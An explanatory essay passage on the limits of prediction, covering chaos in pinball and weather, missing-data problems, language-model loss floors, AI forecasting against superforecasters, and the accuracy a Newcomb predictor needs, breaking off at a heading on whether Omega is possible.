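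The uncertainty principle alone sets a higher limit than 12 bounces. A real pinball weighs about 80 grams, and fixing its position to within an atom's width makes its speed uncertain by only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second, too little to matter. For a ball moving at one metre per second, a launch that balanced the errors in position and speed would start about 10⁻¹⁷ metres off course, and the ball would stay predictable for about 22 bounces. Twelve is better understood as the limit for engineers who can work to the precision of a single atom. The main argument still holds, because 22 bounces is a very short game.

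In quantum mechanics, a wave determines the chance of finding the ball in each place. The wave spreads out as fast as the error in the ordinary calculation, and after a few bounces it covers most of the board. On the standard view, even someone who knew the wave exactly could only give probabilities for where the ball will turn up, so Laplace's intellect would be an optimal predictor of the ball but not a perfect one. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but even under those an observer can't learn the result in advance.

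### How far ahead anyone could predict the weather

Weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of detailed forecasts at about 10 days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. The more familiar limit is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, which found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent studies give slightly longer limits. One found that starting data ten times as accurate as today's would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. Others compared runs of detailed models from nearly identical starting conditions, and found that errors stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

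The atmosphere may limit prediction more strictly than pinball does. In pinball, knowing the launch precisely enough always lets you predict another bounce. In the atmosphere, errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones, because a gust of wind changes faster than a storm. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from the scale of a storm to that of a continent, two days to spread from the next scale down to that of a storm, one day for the step before that, and so on. However small the original error, it will affect the whole continent within 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and better instruments can't extend a forecast past such a limit.

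Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week figure with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They adjusted the starting conditions until the model's forecast matched the weather that followed. For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of cases with longer adjustments, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days. The researchers needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, and it is still unknown whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast.

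It is also unclear whether the adjusted conditions were closer to the truth. When the researchers used them in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at most. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast instead, which improved forecasts by a similar amount. Some of the earlier adjustments may therefore have compensated for GraphCast's faults rather than corrected errors in the description of the atmosphere. When the researchers accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%.

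*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that AI weather models usually lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. One version of Pangu-Weather predicts 24 hours at a time and stays skilful for 9.3 days. Another predicts one hour at a time, so its training data include faster changes. Small errors grow much more quickly in that version, and it stays skilful for only 2.0 days. Leaving out fine detail seems to improve AI models' forecasts while making the models less useful for measuring how predictable the atmosphere is. GraphCast also leaves out fine detail, so its 33-day figure is weak evidence about the real limit, and two to three weeks remains the best-supported estimate.

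### Other limits of physics and computation

Chaos is only one of the reasons why a superintelligence couldn't know or do everything. Genewein and colleagues list these limits:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast information can travel |
| Landauer's principle | The least energy needed to erase a bit of information |
| Bremermann's limit | How fast a computer can run |
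| Bekenstein bound | How much information fits in a finite space with finite energy |
| Real time | How quickly experiments can finish when no simulation is accurate enough to replace them |
| Physical manipulation | What anyone can build with finite energy, and how quickly |
| Observation and control | How precisely anyone can measure or steer a system |
| Complexity theory | Which problems a computer can solve in a practical amount of time |
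| Logic | Which questions a program or a proof can settle at all |

Some of these limits are very remote. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 100-watt computer could in principle erase more than 10²² bits every second. Limits from complexity theory often apply only to the hardest cases. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of points, but in 2006 mathematicians found a route through a particular set of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

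Genewein and colleagues caution that their list doesn't easily show whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Brain simulation illustrates the difficulty. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that neurons sometimes but not always behave chaotically, and that errors then typically grow within a second. When that happens, even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original. But much of what people do is easy to predict. Someone asked their name will usually give it, whatever the exact state of each neuron. Chaos in the brain therefore doesn't settle whether a machine could predict a particular choice.

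### Missing data

More precise measurements help predict chaotic systems, although the returns diminish quickly. For some other problems, which economists call identification problems, collecting more data doesn't help at all. The main example in Dominitz and Manski is a survey that some people don't answer.

In July 2025 the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment, had a response rate of 67.1%. Suppose a survey with that rate asks a yes-or-no question, and half of those who respond say yes. Out of every 1,000 people, 671 respond, about 336 of them say yes, and the other 329 people are a mystery. If all 329 would have said no, the true share of yes answers is about 34%. If all of them would have said yes, it is about 66%. In general, if r is the response rate and m is the share of respondents who say yes, the true share lies between:

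m × r and m × r + (1 − r)

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't respond, so it doesn't depend on how many people were surveyed. A survey of ten million people with the same response rate would measure m very precisely, but the range would still be 34% to 66%.

Researchers usually narrow the range by making an assumption, most commonly that the data are missing at random, so that non-respondents would have answered like respondents with similar characteristics. In the simplest version, the estimate becomes exactly 50%. A weaker assumption, that respondents and non-respondents differ by no more than ten percentage points, gives a range of about 47% to 53%. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off Dominitz and Manski call the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

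Election polls show how wide the range can be without assumptions about non-respondents. In May 2024, 54.4% of respondents to one poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. The data alone were compatible with any level of support from 0.7% to 99.4%. Yet a study of 4,221 US polls from 1998 to 2014 found a typical error of only about 3.5 percentage points. Assumptions about non-respondents can therefore work well, but a pollster can't tell from the responses alone whether those assumptions will work next time.

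Even a full response wouldn't solve medicine's version of the problem, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. Suppose a perfectly run trial finds that 50% of patients recover with a drug and 30% recover without it. The drug may cure 20% of patients and harm nobody, or it may cure 50% and prevent another 30% from recovering. Both possibilities fit the results, and enrolling more patients wouldn't distinguish between them.

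### Whether machines could handle missing data better

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's kind of AI is on course to outperform people at these problems. They found that machine-learning researchers mostly fill gaps with invented values and assume that data are missing at random, as statisticians have long done. They found no machine-learning work that reports a range of possible answers instead. They also criticise the belief that it is safe to assume data are missing at random when a model has enough other information about each person. People with the same age, income and education may still differ in whatever made some of them ignore a survey.

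They are right that intelligence can't extract an answer from data that fit every answer. This is a strong objection to superintelligence as they define it, a machine that solves the problem completely, but a much weaker one to a machine that merely does better than people, since people are missing the same data.

Their evidence for the weaker claim concerns published methods for filling gaps in data, rather than how well AI systems reason about a survey. A language model trained on the economics literature could calculate the range from 34% to 66%, explain why people might not have responded and suggest a credible assumption. A fair test would use old surveys for which researchers later obtained the missing answers from official records, and compare the ranges that machines and experts had proposed. Dominitz and Manski don't make this comparison, but they allow that unpublished research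 may be further ahead and that a future form of AI might find an approach no person would think of.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, applies a similar argument to machines that improve themselves. He argues that how well a machine predicts depends on the accuracy of its calculations, its speed, its initial beliefs and its data. A machine can improve the first two by rewriting its own program, but only until its calculations are exact and its hardware is running as fast as it can. It needs evidence to improve its initial beliefs, and it has to interact with the world to get better data. Benthall concludes that a machine can't become a vastly better predictor just by rewriting itself. That is plausible, but it leaves open how far today's machines are from those limits, and it doesn't apply to a machine that can buy computers and run experiments.

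### Room above human ability

AI Impacts contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, and with chess, which machines now play better than people. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan through more than a few bounces. Chaos theory can determine which of these games a real task resembles only if the task depends on predicting something chaotic.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that extra intelligence helps less with long-term planning than with short-term tasks, because long-term plans depend on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and that the argument shows only that intelligence gives a smaller advantage in long-term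 planning, not that it gives none. It also accepts that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

### Steering instead of predicting

The pinball article describes how expert players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle and then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They perform consistently well by keeping the ball away from the parts of the board where they couldn't predict its path. This suggests the article is wrong to conclude that someone who can't predict a system "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well".

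Even in the chaotic part of the board, frequent small corrections could replace a very precise launch. Without corrections, 100 bounces would require a launch accurate to about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is impossible. If a magnet instead nudges the ball to within 0.1 millimetres of its planned path before each bounce, the error grows to about 0.5 millimetres by the next disk, where the magnet corrects it again. 100 bounces then require no more precision than two. Similarly, you can keep a broom balanced on your hand without knowing which way it would have fallen.

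Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it was not designed to visit, which it reached in 1985.

Control works only if the agent can observe the system and act on it before the errors grow too large. Cloud seeding can influence the weather a little, but AI Impacts notes that controlling it would require daily adjustments. Nobody has the sensors or the power to do this for the whole atmosphere. A machine that can only watch can't control the system at all, so the pinball calculation is a much better argument against a perfect forecaster than against a powerful agent.

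Missing data can similarly be remedied by finding a different kind of data. Dominitz and Manski suggest using official records for people who didn't report their incomes, and follow-up studies for people who ignored a poll. If researchers traced half of the 329 non-respondents in the earlier example, the range would shrink from 33 percentage points to about 16. A machine that was good at finding such sources could outperform people without any new theory of missing data. For some questions, though, no such data exist. Several climate models fit the Earth's only climate history reasonably well but give very different forecasts of future warming, and no one can rerun the twentieth century to see which model is right.

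## How well machines predict in practice

Researchers have to test today's machines to find out how close they come to the best possible predictions. The results differ greatly between text, weather, people's lives and world events.

### The loss floor of language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Its developers adjust it to reduce its log loss, so better prediction is the explicit goal of this stage of training. To see how the loss falls, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fits the results with this formula:

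L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss falls towards a floor, E. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69. They used natural logarithms, so this is about 2.44 bits per token. They wrote that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes E that way.

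*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, fitted the same formula to data recovered from one of the original charts and revised the estimated floor to about 1.82. Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants put its loss 0.25 above the original floor, while the corrected ones put it 0.16 above the revised floor, which leaves over a third less room for improvement.

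*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. A byte is usually one letter of English text. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, about 7% higher.

The evidence does not show that language models are within 7% of perfect knowledge of the text's probabilities. A model's loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the extra loss from the model's own errors, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, and researchers can measure only the total. They therefore estimate the entropy, E, by extending a curve far beyond the largest model, and the answer depends on the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), which studies models trained on computer code, Hoffmann's formula gave a substantial floor, while a formula called Farseer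 gave one close to zero. Even much shorter extrapolations can fail. In a test in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), Hoffmann's formula predicted losses poorly when the largest test run used 50 times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit.

The floor also varies with the kind of model, which it shouldn't if it measures only the text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher floor for diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in varying orders, than for models that write from left to right. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) examines how loss falls as models see more of the preceding text. Extending the curves for four model families to unlimited context gave limits between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character, although all four were predicting text from the same web collection. At most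 one of these limits can be the text's entropy, and probably none is, because each may include the model's own errors.

Entropy depends on how much context the forecaster has. The name of a murderer in the last chapter may be hard to guess for someone who reads only that page but obvious to someone who has read the whole book. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that entropy falls steadily with longer context and eventually levels off. That level is hard to find because estimates converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes.

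The lowest average loss a model has achieved on text it has never seen is an upper limit on the entropy, because that loss can't be below the entropy. The fitted floor doesn't provide such a limit, and nobody has a comparable lower limit.

### Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 post, Yudkowsky argues that language models could surpass the people whose text they learn from. He suggests that predicting all the text on the internet could require more intelligence than any of its writers had.

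One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A writer can pick 83 and 97, multiply them and write "8051, 83, 97", but a predictor sees 8051 first and has to work out the factors before they appear. Similarly, scientists write up an experiment after they know how it turned out, while someone predicting the paper word by word has to foresee the results.

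Suppose the two primes have 300 digits each and the smaller one always comes first. No publicly known method could find them from their product in a practical amount of time, so a predictor would lose about 1,000 bits on the first prime. It could then get the second by dividing the product by the first. The product determines both primes, so their entropy given the product is zero, and the predictor's loss comes entirely from a lack of computing power, unlike the loss on a biased coin.

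Yudkowsky is right about the task, and there is also direct evidence that human performance isn't the limit. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people were consistently worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token. Those models couldn't write as well as the people they beat, so predicting text and writing it are different skills.

The argument doesn't show that training will produce the abilities that perfect prediction would require. Lists of factored numbers are a tiny part of the internet, so a model could fail on every one of them and hardly raise its average loss. Today's best models outperform most people at mathematics, but their developers also trained them to solve problems by trial and error, so their success doesn't show how good text prediction alone would have made them.

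Yudkowsky also claims that a language model's training task is harder than being a human, but this compares a task with a creature. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are predictors too, because the brain learns partly by predicting what it will sense next. Nobody is close to perfect at that either. If the human task is to predict every sight and sound, including the next line of a physics lecture, then it also has no obvious limit at human intelligence, and the comparison gives no reason to think that a language model must become smarter than a person.

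### AI weather models

Weather forecasting shows that a good existing method may be further from the limit of predictability than it looks. Physical models use equations for air, heat and water to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models instead learn patterns from decades of past weather.

In 2023 Google DeepMind compared its AI model GraphCast with the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), one of the most accurate in the world. GraphCast did better on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a quantity such as temperature, an altitude and a number of days ahead. GenCast, which DeepMind described in 2024, produces an ensemble of possible forecasts, so researchers can also judge its probabilities. It beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets when tested on weather from 2019, a year left out of its training. ECMWF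 began running its own AI model alongside the physical one in February 2025, and reported that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures.

Physical models are still necessary. AI models learn from reconstructions of past weather made partly with physical models, and most still need a similar reconstruction of today's weather as a starting point. Physical models can also be more accurate when the weather is most unusual. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physical model beat leading AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to predict less extreme conditions than occurred, perhaps because their training data contained nothing like the new records.

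Before AI models, the range of useful weather forecasts had been growing by about a day per decade. AI models then improved on the best physical models within a few years, without needing better observations, so the earlier slow progress did not mean that the physical models were almost as good as possible.

An article in Lawfare argues that political and social events will remain harder to predict than the weather, because governments and companies react to one another. The weather doesn't react to how people prepare for it. This is a good reason to expect different limits on prediction, but it doesn't show where the limit for social events is.

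### Predicting how people's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested predictions about individual lives. It used data from a study of families with children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also received some of the data on six outcomes at age 15 and had to predict the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

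The organisers scored predictions with R², on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. The winning methods, many of which used complex machine learning, did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

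These results don't show that most of a child's future is random, because the teams could learn from only a few thousand families and the surveys may have missed important things. In an analysis published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues investigated this by interviewing 40 of the families. They distinguished errors that no method could avoid with the same variables from errors caused by having too few families to learn from. Researchers can reduce the first kind by measuring something new. Events after age nine are harder to account for, because they can change a child's grades but can't appear in the earlier data.

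Larger datasets can help. A 2024 study by Germans Savcisens and colleagues used work, income and health records for about six million people in Denmark. Their model, life2vec, predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and was right about 78% of the time on a test group in which half had died. This result can't be compared directly with the Fragile Families scores, because death is a different outcome and health records contain strong clues about it. The 78% figure also depends on the share of the test group that had died. Few Danes of that age die within four years, so always predicting survival would be right much more than 78% of the time in the general population, but would never identify anyone at risk.

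### AI and superforecasters

Tests on future events have an important advantage over tests on past ones because the answers can't be in a model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events.

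In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

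The comparison has weaknesses, some of which FRI acknowledged. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and FRI had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with a human score that is two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable because people may also have improved since then, especially if they now use AI.

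Another problem is that forecasters could see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculated what someone would score by simply copying it. The scores use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). ForecastBench converts the average to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which 100 is perfect:

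| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have done better if they had copied the market price. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, and 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because some of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled out those two before the analysis, so it is fair to test them without the correction, and both then do significantly better than the price. This is modest evidence that their forecasts contain information that the price doesn't reflect.

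The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems by asking people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring tournament, in which ten professional forecasters and the bots were scored on the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus made a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions and combined their forecasts.

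For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A negative score means the professionals did better. The table uses figures from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the last column shows what each average would mean if the professionals had given the right answer 60%:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
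|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals still did better as individuals and took the top four places in a combined ranking, but in spring they had held nine of the top ten.

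De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a separate open competition, on 20 August 2026, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Across these tests, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans, and some may be slightly better.

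### Whether people are already near the ceiling

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think people are already close to the limit of accuracy because much of the remaining error is irreducible. In a presentation of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan contrasts most tasks with chess, where machines have far surpassed people.

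The newest results neither refute nor confirm this prediction. AI systems have matched people without meaningfully outperforming them, and they would reach this point whether they were about to stop at the human level or go far beyond it. The rapid improvement since mid-2025 makes the second possibility more plausible, but two close seasons on Metaculus are too few to show where the trend will go.

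In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. Daniel Reeves makes the case for a ceiling. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, because people wouldn't watch games with a predictable winner. World events offer more room for skill than football does, since professionals on Metaculus improve on guessing 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the football study.

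Alexander also estimates that when a market full of strong forecasters gives 50% to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. He bases these numbers on rough analogies, including one with chess, so they are a guess at the size of the gain rather than evidence of a ceiling. But by these estimates, a machine could be clearly superhuman at forecasting and still be very uncertain about most hard questions.

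People can already see how to reduce some forecasting errors, so those errors can't be part of any limit on accuracy. In the spring tournament, a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone, so the best bot wasn't at the limit. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One surprise could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias that forecasters could correct. Such a bias would also mean that they aren't epistemically efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, about AI progress.

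An accuracy score alone can't show whether a forecaster is making this kind of correctable error or has reached a true ceiling. Without market prices, ForecastBench's own models barely beat a forecaster who always says 50%. If nobody had tried giving them the prices, their scores might have suggested that the events were almost unpredictable. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a ceiling for social events but says nobody knows where it is. A plateau would be stronger evidence of a ceiling if it persisted while researchers tried new methods and data, though they might still have overlooked something.

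FRI is developing a more direct test with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the game many times from the same saved position and count how often each outcome occurs. They can compare a forecast with the actual probabilities to measure how much of the error a better forecaster could have avoided. They can also change one decision and see its effect, which would test conditional forecasts, such as how the economy will do if a certain party wins. When FRI tested AI systems on real-world conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

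## Newcomb's problem and how accurate its predictor must be

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice that someone has already predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers you two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you can't see which. You may take only Box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

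The being put the million in Box B if it predicted that you would take only that box. It left Box B empty if it predicted that you would take both boxes or choose at random, such as by flipping a coin. You know all this, and the being has already set up the boxes.

Later writers usually call the being Omega. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, Omega plays only once with each person, and Box A may burn up if you leave it behind, so nobody can come back for it. The payoffs are:

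| Your choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point out that people who take only Box B nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the money is already either in Box B or not, and that in either column of the table, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

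Nozick found that people divided about evenly on the problem, though almost everyone thought the answer was obvious and many thought the other half were "just being silly". In 1974 he went through letters from 148 readers for Martin Gardner's Scientific American column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of these, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five suggested ways to cheat, and the other 17 thought that the problem or its predictor was impossible. Philosophers lean toward taking both boxes. The wiki entry *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of them chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

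### The accuracy threshold

Evidential decision theory ranks each option by how well you would expect to do if you learned that you had chosen it. Let p be the chance that Omega predicts correctly, whichever choice you make. The expected payoffs are:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

The first is larger when p is above 0.5005, or 50.05%. Omega therefore needs to be only slightly better than a coin flip:

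| Omega's accuracy | Expected payoff for one box | Expected payoff for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is low because Box B can hold a thousand times as much as Box A. If the larger prize were only $1,200, Omega would have to be right about 92% of the time. The threshold also rises if you value extra money less as you get richer. Someone who considers $1,000,000 only ten times as good as $1,000, and just as good as $1,001,000, would need Omega to be right about 53% of the time.

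A single figure for accuracy can be misleading, because Omega might be better at predicting one choice than the other. Let p₁ be its accuracy for people who take one box and p₂ its accuracy for people who take both. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p₁ + p₂ is more than 1.001. Suppose 90% of people take one box, and a predictor always predicts one box. It is right 90% of the time, but p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so the sum is 1, which is below the threshold. Taking both boxes pays more in this case because Box B is always full.

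*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) studies a version in which Omega estimates the probability that you will take one box, then fills Box B with that probability. Suppose you and Omega have the same information and both think there is a 70% chance that you will take one box. Box B then has a 70% chance of being full whatever you do. Its contents match your choice 58% of the time, well above 50.05%, but two-boxing is still better by $1,000. Hoang shows that one-boxing is better only if you expect Omega to know sufficiently more than you do about how you will decide.

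How Omega predicts also matters. A commenter in *Is Omega Impossible?*, a LessWrong discussion, imagines a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. Some people are honest, so this predictor might well do better than chance. But if you knew its method, you could promise to take one box and then take both.

### Why causal decision theory takes both boxes

Causal decision theory ranks each option by what it would cause. Let q be the chance that Box B is full when you walk in. Your choice can't affect what is already in the box, so one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Omega's accuracy doesn't appear in this calculation, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes even if Omega is right 99% of the time, knowing they will probably leave with $1,000.

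Nozick defended this kind of reasoning with a story about a man who doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a taste for scholarship. The son would prefer to be an academic, but he considers becoming a baseball player because few baseball players carry the gene. This would be absurd, because his career can't change who his father was, only his evidence about it. Two-boxers think one-boxers make the same mistake when they leave the $1,000 behind.

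One-boxers ask why, if two-boxing is rational, the people who do it end up poorer. A common answer is that Omega has decided to reward irrational people. Another, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls the "opportunity defence", is that the two-boxers who got $1,000 never had an opportunity to get more, because Box B was empty when they arrived.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory, in which you treat your choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure. Omega predicts your choice using a model of that procedure. They compare you and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are adding 6,288 and 1,048, it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other still shows 7,336. Similarly, when you imagine taking both boxes, you should imagine that Omega's model took both too. If Omega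 is 99% accurate, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in evidential decision theory.

The two theories recommend different choices in cases like the inherited disease. A gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist would become an academic. Her choice in Newcomb's problem likewise depends on how Omega makes its predictions as well as how accurate they are. She would take both boxes if Omega had predicted her choice from a gene that merely tends to go with one-boxing, however accurate those predictions were.

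Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a causal decision theorist would sign a binding promise to take one box before Omega made its prediction, but wouldn't sign one to avoid an activity that is merely correlated with a disease. This is good evidence that the two cases differ. It doesn't show that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are full, because the promise would have influenced the prediction and the later choice can't.

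Functional decision theory is weakest where it relies on imagining that a fixed procedure gives a different output. Such a procedure gives only one output for a given input, so any other output is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what else would be different if the output were, and call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The answer is clear if Omega runs an exact copy of you, but much less clear if Omega predicts you with 60% accuracy from your essays.

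### What changes at exactly 100%

If Omega is never wrong, two of the four outcomes, $0 and $1,001,000, are impossible. The choice then seems to be between $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The argument for two-boxing depends on comparing two payoffs in the same column of the table, but now only one payoff in each column is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking a causal decision theorist, as he leaves with his $1,000, what would have happened if he had taken only Box B. He says he would have left with nothing. For that to happen, a perfect predictor would have had to be wrong about him, so they conclude that he is considering the wrong hypotheticals.

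A two-boxer can reply that a predictor that has never been wrong could still have been wrong. A train that has been on time every day could still have been late if a tree had fallen on the line. Similarly, if the two-boxer had taken one box, Omega would have made its first mistake, which is consistent with its actual record. The reply fails if Omega could not have been wrong. The two-boxer then has to say either that Box B would have been full if he had taken one box, or that he could not have taken one box.

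Hoang describes a separate problem that arises if you are already certain you will take both boxes. Evidential reasoning uses the expected payoff given that you take one box, but you have assigned that choice a probability of zero, so the expected payoff is undefined. An infallible Omega doesn't cause this problem as long as its prediction is hidden, since you can still be unsure what you will do.

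Raising Omega's accuracy from 99.9999% to 100% adds only $1 to the expected payoff of one-boxing and takes only $1 from that of two-boxing. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor as a special case, and that the temptation to do so is a known cognitive illusion. That seems right for anyone who thinks in terms of expected payoffs. Someone who takes both boxes at 99.9999% but only one at 100% would have to explain why removing a one-in-a-million chance of error should change their choice.

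### Whether Omega is possible

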